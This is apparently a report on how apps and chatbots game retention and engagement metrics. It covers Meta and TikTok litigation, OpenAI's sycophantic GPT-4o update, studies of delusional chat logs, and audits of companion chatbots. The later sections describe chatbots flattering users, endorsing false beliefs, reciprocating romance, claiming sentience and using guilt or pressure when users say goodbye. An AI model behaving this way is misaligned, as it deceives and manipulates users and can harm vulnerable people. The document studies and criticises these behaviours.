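A model that predicts clicks can send notifications to people who would have opened the app anyway. The newer method instead notifies people who are less likely to open it without a prompt. With this method, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement, so the extra ones had apparently interrupted people without increasing it.

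This was an improvement for people like Ruth, but less clearly for Lena. The method selects people who probably wouldn't have come back without an alert. Lena may be glad to learn of a friend's message, or she may wish she hadn't been alerted. Predicting whether she wants the alert, as Facebook's system does, could help, depending on how heavily the system weighs that prediction against the chance that she opens the app.

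### More sessions for teenagers

Tennessee took Meta to trial in 2026 over claims that Instagram was hurting children and that the company had misled parents. Instagram's top data scientist told the jury that the company aimed to increase teenagers' sessions, not the time they spent in the app, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. He admitted that the time they spent there had also been rising.

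This is a retention goal, much like the sessions per user that Bing's engineers chose. But a company that raises sessions will usually raise time as well:

time in the app = number of sessions × average length of a session

A teenager who opens Instagram ten times a day for six minutes each time spends an hour a day there. Two more visits of the same length add 12 minutes. Total time stays level only if the visits get shorter. So we'd expect the rise in time from a successful push for more sessions, even if nobody at Instagram was trying to increase it.

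Sessions are also a worse measure for Instagram than for a search engine, because Instagram can prompt one by sending a notification. If notifications split a user's half-hour evening visit into three ten-minute visits, the number of sessions triples, but the user spends the same time in the app and has a more interrupted evening.

This is good evidence of Instagram's goal, because the data scientist was in a position to know it. It is much weaker evidence of gaming, because we can't tell from the goal alone how the company increased sessions or whether teenagers were glad of them.

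Witnesses disagreed about whether teenagers' use had become harmful. In Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*, a Meta safety executive accepts that addiction to Instagram may occur but sees no evidence so far of anything beyond "problematic use". Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies* reports a former Facebook safety executive's testimony that Meta's definition of that term was deficient and lacked data. A company can report very little problematic use if it defines the term narrowly or doesn't collect the data.

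Meta's defence was that its interests and children's interests coincide. The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm said that protecting children also protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. The notification experiment partly supports this argument, since the version that satisfied users more also led to more use in the end. However, this took most of a year, and until then the company's metrics were better for the version that users liked less.

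### Snapchat's streaks

Snapchat shows two friends a count of how many days in a row they have both sent each other a picture or video. If either misses a day, both lose the streak. This feature is very well suited to raising next-day retention, and each streak brings back two people.

The longer a streak runs, the more a user loses by leaving the app. If Lena has a 300-day streak with a friend, she can't take a day off without ending it for both of them. She might send a photo of the ceiling before bed to keep it going. In its retention figures, the company would record that as a return, the same as an evening of conversation.

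The public evidence that this happens on a large scale is weak. Two teenagers sued Snap, Snapchat's parent company, along with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, in Los Angeles, blaming the apps for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The News International's *Snap settles with teens in high-stakes trial over social media addiction* lists streaks among the features that allegedly drove compulsive use. The other companies had already settled with the two plaintiffs when Snap did. Bell's *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled on 2 November 2026, the day its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was due to testify. The terms are confidential. The companies deny that they designed their apps to addict young people, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

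The case against Snapchat's streaks remains an allegation. Comparing people with and without streaks wouldn't settle it, because people who already open the app every day are more likely to build them. A better test would be to hide the count from whole groups of friends chosen at random, measure how often they came back, and ask whether they missed it. Some probably would, because a streak can be a small daily sign of friendship or a useful push towards something a person wants to do regularly. If people visited less without the count and were just as happy, streaks would count as gaming retention in the strict sense.

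### Autoplay and endless scroll

Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. Endless scroll, also called infinite scroll, loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of a feed, so there is no last page at which to stop. Both mainly affect how long a visit lasts, so they raise retention less directly than alerts or streaks do.

The man who released infinite scroll in 2006 testified in the Tennessee trial that he needed fewer than ten lines of code to add a time delay that got him to stop scrolling, according to Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*. If a short delay is enough to make someone stop, they probably didn't want the next post very much. But this is one person's experience, and it doesn't show whether he came back later.

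Endless scroll could raise or lower retention. Longer visits may strengthen the habit of using an app, as the phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests. But they may also include more unwanted videos, which could drive people away, as the results of Zou and colleagues suggest.

No public experiment appears to separate these effects. A company could test them by giving a random group of users a feed that pauses after every twenty videos. If those users came back less often but were just as satisfied with their visits, the endless feed would be gaming retention. If they came back more often, the company would be giving up retention for watch time. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that these features make it harder to stop.

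### How the Meta trials ended

A separate case against Meta went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried it for a coalition of 29 states. They alleged that Meta designed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities, and that it hid the harm. Meta denied the allegations.

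In the states' child safety trial against Meta, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had worked on safety, described a company culture obsessed with increasing user numbers, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged teenagers to close the app. Meta had promoted it publicly, but an internal document showed that only 1.8% of teens used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

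The document is good evidence that the feature did little, but it doesn't show that teenagers were happy with how much they used Instagram. Most adults in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues used a time-limit tool after researchers guided them through it, so take-up probably depends a lot on how a company presents a tool. Companies that use retention to decide whether to launch a feature therefore have an awkward incentive. A safety feature that hardly anyone uses barely reduces the number of sessions, so it would pass almost any retention test, while one that many teenagers used might fail.

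Meta and the states settled in the second week of the Oakland trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. Meta did not admit wrongdoing and expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, or $17.1 billion if other platforms accept comparable terms and certain other conditions are met. Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* reports that the deal also ended Tennessee's trial. Neither trial therefore produced a verdict for Meta to appeal.

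The settlement is weak evidence that the states' claims were true, even though the payment was large. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company facing that much risk might settle even if it expected to win.

The settlement changes several of the disputed features for users under 18 in the participating states. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must by default block notifications from 10 pm to 7 am and, during the school year, from 8 am to 3 pm, a total of 16 hours on a school day. Meta must also block access from midnight to 6 am and limit use to two hours a day, unless a parent lifts these restrictions. According to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*, teenagers will also see a prompt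 after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling and will be able to turn autoplay off. Direct messages are exempt from the school-hours block on notifications.

The notification blocks are the part most likely to reduce return visits. The two-hour limit restricts time, but a teenager could use it up in one sitting or in forty three-minute visits, and a team aiming for more sessions would prefer the forty visits.

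Meta wants its rivals to accept similar rules and says the approach will only succeed if they do. It has a commercial reason to say so, since a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok instead, but it is also correct. If only one company stops sending alerts at night, its rivals may gain the visits it gives up, and teenagers may sleep no more than before. The settlement allows for this by lowering the daily limit to one hour and extending the night-time block to run from 10 pm to 7 am if other platforms agree to similar terms.

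The settlement could produce better evidence than the trials did. Florida refused to join and says it will go to trial. If Meta keeps its normal settings there, researchers could compare teenagers in Florida with those in neighbouring states, before and after the settlement's changes. They would need to measure visits and ask teenagers how they feel about their use. This comparison would be weaker than an A/B test because states differ in other ways, but unlike most A/B tests, it would include whole groups of friends.

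Meta is still contesting two other cases. In one, a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 found Meta and Google negligent and blamed them for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes 70%, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta said teenagers' mental health can't be linked to a single app. Google said the case rested on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it calls a streaming platform, not a social media site. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta has done so.

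Meta is also challenging judgments totaling $942 million in New Mexico, in a case that covered child sexual exploitation as well as mental health. The judge ordered a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18.

The Los Angeles verdict is stronger evidence than an allegation, because a jury heard both sides. But the jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence had harmed one person. They didn't have to decide whether autoplay or endless scroll generally brings people back more often, or whether that leaves most users worse off.

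### The EU's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In preliminary findings under the Act, published on 6 February 2026, the European Commission said that TikTok had failed to assess adequately how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

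The Commission argues that constantly rewarding people with new content increases their urge to keep scrolling. It cites research suggesting that this can lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026). The Commission is inferring what these features probably do on TikTok from research on such features. Its argument concerns longer visits more than return visits, although it also covers notifications, which bring people back directly. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

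In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make recommendations less engagement-driven, according to Erkul Dayanç (2026), in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*. Users could still turn autoplay and infinite scroll back on, and if the setting were easy to find, the number who did would be evidence of how much users value them.

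On 6 November, the European Commission issued a further preliminary finding, on TikTok's recommendation algorithm. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which users who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. The Commission found that pressing TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed. TikTok calls these findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026).

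The case was still open in November 2026, so the Commission's findings were still accusations, though they were based on an investigation of more than two years. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The maximum would be about $11 billion if the Commission counts the revenue of TikTok's parent, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025.

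The Commission's suggested changes include relying more on users' stated preferences and no longer using viewing time to choose videos, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Ignoring viewing time would remove one cause of the feed favouring videos that people watch without wanting to. But TikTok could still choose videos by whether people come back the next day, and a video that upsets someone might bring them back.

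## Documented cases in assistants and companion chatbots

A chatbot's replies can bring people back without alerts or streaks, which makes it harder to tell what its developers intended. Snapchat's developers chose to build streaks, but nobody at OpenAI wrote the messages in which ChatGPT told users they were geniuses. That flattery came from training, and OpenAI released the model partly because people in an A/B test kept coming back.

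### How OpenAI released a flattering update

In early 2023 OpenAI hired a company to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalls that some colleagues didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025 the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

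That month, engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and tried those on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with praise. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to GG,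 the previous version, from late March.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), agrees with the Times on the main point. OpenAI went with good test results over the unease of a few experts, and now calls that the wrong decision. But the two accounts differ on details. OpenAI lists thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, and doesn't mention return rates. It also says its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. These could both be true if the discussion never made it into the formal review, but the employees' version suggests that OpenAI knew more before the launch.

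### What training did and what the A/B test did

ChatGPT became overly flattering, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained it to maximise retention. User approval shaped the model during training, and OpenAI considered return rates later, when choosing which version to release.

In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

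A simplified example shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose training favours whichever reply has the higher total of

reward = main score + w × user approval

An honest reply has a main score of 8 and an approval score of 5, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The weight w starts at 0.2, and two separate changes would each raise it by 0.2.

| | w | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
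| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Either change alone | 0.4 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 |

Flattery wins once w passes 0.5. A team that tested each change separately would see the honest reply win both times.

In addition to thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima. People at the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, and one person who worked on it described the effect as a "wow" bump. Early versions trained heavily on these choices reportedly did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. OpenAI's capability tests therefore couldn't explain why so many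 more people were coming back, though users may still have benefited from changes a science test wouldn't measure, such as clearer explanations or a kinder tone.

The A/B test then picked HH from the shortlist. If there were five candidates, that choice carried at most about 2.3 bits of information, far less than millions of user choices. Training therefore probably produced most of the flattery, and the A/B test helped it get released even though some people had noticed it. Ignoring return rates might not have changed the outcome, because users also preferred HH's answers. Of the checks OpenAI has described, only the experts' impressions weighed against HH.

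In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if it measured satisfaction by something other than whether users returned daily, since HH had done well on that measure too. People might have tired of the praise after a few months, as they did of Facebook's frequent notifications, but OpenAI withdrew HH too soon to find out.

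### From the rollback to GPT-4o's retirement

ChatGPT still flattered users after OpenAI went back to GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG had improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by returning to an older version. Hundreds of millions of people a day therefore kept using a model that OpenAI considered too flattering.

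The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, and To Vima reports that most involved GPT-4o. We would expect that even if all chatbots were equally risky, because GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis rather than accompanying one already under way, though in some of them it plainly encouraged false beliefs.

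Psychosis, mania and emotional attachment among users would hardly show up in a retention figure. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. If all 1.2 million came back every day, or if they all quit, overall weekly retention would change by less than 0.2 percentage points.

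In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but users objected so strongly that it quickly restored the model for paying subscribers. Some users said they needed more time to move creative work to a new model, and some liked GPT-4o's warmth.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

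This goal isn't purely about retention, because a company can also reach it by signing up new people or by getting someone who uses ChatGPT on 20 days a month to use it on 21. A team that has just made a chatbot less flattering and has about ten weeks to raise daily use has an obvious reason to make it warmer again, though the goal doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the flattery back. The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend, and said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". In December he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on those signals and could now get the benefits.

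OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). That could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates demand for a model that people were attached to, because only subscribers had access and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials also said internally that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

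More than 20,000 people signed petitions about GPT-4o, most of them to keep it. One man told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. Another user wrote on X that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it" (Fortune, 2026). Altman had said in October that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm they didn't want.

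Users would have come back every day whether the model had helped them turn their lives around or persuaded them that they were prophets. The petitions are better evidence of value than return visits, because people made an effort to explain what they would lose. Still, people can badly miss a familiar persona even if the conversations were not good for them.

OpenAI's target may have shifted since then. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI executives told staff in December 2026 to treat revenue growth as their "North Star". Retention would still matter, since much of a subscription's revenue comes from renewals.

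### Does flattery make people want to return?

HH differed from the other candidates in many ways, so the A/B test couldn't show that flattery was what brought people back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 American participants.

Researchers gave 11 leading models requests for advice and counted how often the replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than human advisers. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Reddit voters aren't a neutral standard and may be harsher than a friend, but a model that disagrees with a clear verdict about half the time is probably not judging each case on its merits.

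In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a conflict where readers had blamed them, and read either an AI reply that took their side or one that agreed with the readers. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues set up the chatbot either to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models do or to avoid endorsing them.

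| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Their own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

*Effect of a flattering reply compared with a non-flattering one.*

People who got the flattering replies also rated them higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that flattery raised quality ratings by 9% in each. Neither a warm style nor telling people that the reply came from a person significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company therefore couldn't remove these effects by making its chatbot sound more like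 a machine.

The experiments measured whether people intended to return, minutes after a single conversation. HH's result is evidence of what people actually did, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Together they make a fairly good case that flattery can raise retention, but they don't show how long the effect lasts.

It's also less certain that flattery misled people in the live experiment than in the other two. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, and no outsiders had judged those conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. In the imagined conflicts, a clear majority of outsiders had judged against them.

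This case also shows a weakness in the strict test for gaming retention. The test relies on people's own account of whether they are better off, and flattery can improve that account as well as retention. If Tom falls out with his brother and a chatbot assures him that he did nothing wrong, he may rate the advice highly, come back for more and never ring his brother. A company that checked retention against Tom's ratings would find that the two agreed and miss the problem.

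### Chat logs from people who became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of whom the researchers found through a support group. One of the users had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. When the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

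There were too many messages to read by hand, so the researchers had a language model label each one against 28 categories, such as romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. In a check of 560 labels, the model's labels matched the researchers' majority view about 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% attached grand significance to the user or their ideas. About one in five implied that the chatbot had feelings or consciousness.

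In the same study, conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after a romantic message, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They also continued longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

These correlations could arise even if romantic messages had no effect. Suppose Lena has two kinds of conversation with a chatbot. She asks for recipes, which takes 10 messages, and on lonely evenings she talks for 200. Romantic messages appear only in the evening conversations. At the halfway point, a recipe conversation has 5 messages left and an evening one has 100. A romantic message would seem to make the conversation 20 times as long, but the real cause would be the kind of evening she was having. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came, but that wouldn't remove this problem, because the two messages being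 compared both come at the halfway point.

Heavy use could also lead to talk of love or consciousness, because the longer people talk, the more chances they have to raise these topics. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. They had no comparison group of similar users who came to no harm, so we can't tell whether romance or claims of sentience were unusually common in these conversations.

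The order of messages is a little more informative. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. So the chatbots often reciprocated romantic interest that the user had expressed first, when a person might not have. It would take an experiment to establish whether this kept anyone talking. The trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues comes closest, but its participants came back on a schedule rather than when they chose.

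The study also measures engagement, through conversation length, rather than whether people returned. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months, so they clearly returned often. But they were in the sample because their use had gone badly wrong, and a chatbot with the same habits might not bring most other people back more often than a chatbot without them.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

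Companies that make companion chatbots have a stronger commercial reason to keep people talking, because the conversation is the product. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was an early example of how dependent users could become. It once ran on an OpenAI model. When it began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

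*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied the moment when a user says goodbye. Unlike users of a video feed, some chatbot users say goodbye, which tells the app that they're about to leave. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations.

To see how apps respond, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

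| App | Goodbyes that met a manipulative reply |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also implied that leaving would hurt them, pressed for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some wrote as if they were physically holding the user back. The researchers report an average of 37.4% across the first five apps, which excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%.

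These rates are per goodbye. If people say goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and 37.4% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, then about 4% to 9% of all conversations include one. The share would be higher for people who talk for a long time, since they say goodbye more often.

An experiment with 1,161 American adults then tested whether the tactics work. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, chose a farewell message and got one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

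| Reply to the goodbye | Time before leaving | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

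All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The researchers' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages sent after the curiosity hook. The hook kept people there about six times as long, but that was only 82 extra seconds, or 9% of a 15-minute conversation. It's also hard to read "one more thing" without asking what it is, which accounts for at least one of the extra messages.

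Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The best evidence comes from a third experiment, with 1,160 people, which compared the curiosity hook with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. People who got the hook were 15 to 18 points more curious on a 100-point scale, but both groups expected to enjoy continuing about the same amount, at 56 to 58 points. The hook worked just as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so it didn't depend on an established relationship. With the other tactics, anger explained some of the extra messages, and guilt explained none. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to reconnect later that evening after the chatbot described grabbing their arm.

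This is a clear experimental case of gaming an engagement metric. People chatted for longer and sent more messages, but people didn't expect to enjoy the extra conversation. The evidence on retention is weaker because nobody tracked whether people came back. The experiment on quitting asked about a hypothetical app, and participants in the chat experiment had to say goodbye when the researchers told them to, so they may have felt less strongly about leaving than someone with their own reason to go.

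Grabbing the user's arm raised intention to quit by 28 points, and claiming to exist only for the user raised it by 24. The curiosity hook, which was the most effective tactic, had no detectable effect on intention to quit. A company that approves launches based on conversation length might approve all five tactics. If intention to quit does predict quitting, a company that used retention over several months instead would probably reject the clingy tactics but still approve the curiosity hook.

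Kentucky sued the developer of Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it had put profit ahead of children's safety. The audit of goodbyes is relevant because it found that about a quarter of goodbyes on Character.AI received a manipulative reply. But the audit doesn't show whether anyone at the company wanted those replies or knew about them, and the state's allegation isn't itself evidence of the company's motive.

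### Learned, designed or copied

A chatbot might plead with a departing user for several reasons. Its training could have rewarded replies that kept people talking, or someone could have instructed it to play a needy character. It could also be imitating the human writing it learned from, in which friends protest when someone leaves early and lovers say they can't live without each other.

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of learning, but it learned to please users rather than to retain them. Its training rewarded replies that users liked, and OpenAI traced the flattery to a change in that reward. Some of the warmth was also deliberate. Model Behavior, the team that objected to HH, had spent years making ChatGPT sound less like a cautious robot and more like an empathetic friend. OpenAI then chose the HH update partly for its return rates, so the company selected for retention after training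 for approval. Chai's filter, which picked replies by predicting whether users would keep talking, is much closer to a system that learned to retain users.

In the audit of goodbyes, Chai had the fewest manipulative farewells of the five apps that used them. This is surprising because we might expect Chai to have the most if training on user behaviour were their main source. But this is only one company, and it may have changed its methods since it described them in 2023. A filter trained on all kinds of replies might also have little effect on goodbyes.

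Copying explains much of what the audit found, even without such training. A reply where the chatbot grabs the user's arm reads like role-play fiction, and the manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, before the chatbot could have learned anything about the user. On several of the apps, users write the characters themselves, and some presumably ask for a jealous boyfriend. In the delusion logs, the chatbots that returned a user's declaration of love may also have been continuing the scene.

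The apps' choices still matter. Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in 200 attempts, so companies can evidently avoid them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked from the popular characters that the app displayed. If clingy characters keep people talking, and an app promotes the characters that people talk to most, it will promote clingy ones even if it never trains a model on what users do.

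A company could separate these explanations by sending the same goodbyes to the same character before and after training the model on user behaviour. If the pleading were just as common before training, the training would not have caused it. None of the companies in the audit appears to have published this comparison.

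## Signals proposed in place of retention

A company can't tell from a return visit whether its chatbot gave good advice or just made it awkward to leave. Most of the other signals that researchers and companies have proposed involve asking users something or checking what happened to them afterwards. A system trained on any of these signals could learn to game it too.

### Surveys about single items

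The simplest alternative is to ask people about a post or video just after they see it. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys. Surveys have an advantage over buttons like "report" or "see less" because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. At most a few per cent of users press those buttons, and some do so strategically, for instance by reporting posts they want to suppress.

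Very few people answer surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kuaishou system that shows viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a click, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Ranking requires a score for every candidate video, so platforms train a model on the few answers they get to predict how everyone else would have answered.

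These predictions can be weak. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. If both follow bell curves, such a model puts two random videos in the right order about 56% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The model can still help when there are many videos to choose from. The top-scoring video out of 100 would be about 0.5 standard deviations more satisfying than a random one, compared with 2.5 for a perfect model.

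The predictions of satisfaction rely partly on engagement, such as watch time, so a video maker who learns to raise watch time can raise predicted satisfaction without making viewers more satisfied.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found big differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Asking whether a video was "worth your time" sets a low bar, so the answers barely separate decent videos from excellent ones. A company can also pick the question that gives the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a good cause, but a company could just as easily look for a question that favours engagement.

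Surveys can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts using predicted answers to a survey about whether posts were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Kuaishou's engineers had to stop the behavioural data from drowning out the survey answers. They gave the answers their own part of the network, which learns to put videos that people called satisfying above ones they didn't. The main part still learns from behaviour, but an extra training term pushes its ranking towards the survey answers. Li and colleagues ran seven-day A/B tests in two settings:

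| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

This is what we'd expect if the videos got better, but the app surveys only people who have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. If a misleading clip loses most viewers after three seconds, the app never surveys those disappointed viewers.

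*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts predicted satisfaction into the training reward. One network estimates how satisfied users were with everything they consumed, including items they never rated. A second network learns what to recommend from a reward that uses those estimates. The paper reports promising results from live experiments on a large platform. The risk is that the second network learns to recommend items that the first overrates, much as Netflix's better models scored higher on the proxy reward without satisfying members more. At Kuaishou's response rate, more than 9,999 in every 10,000 satisfaction scores would be estimates, so users' actual answers would be slow to correct such errors.

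### Asking whether people will come back

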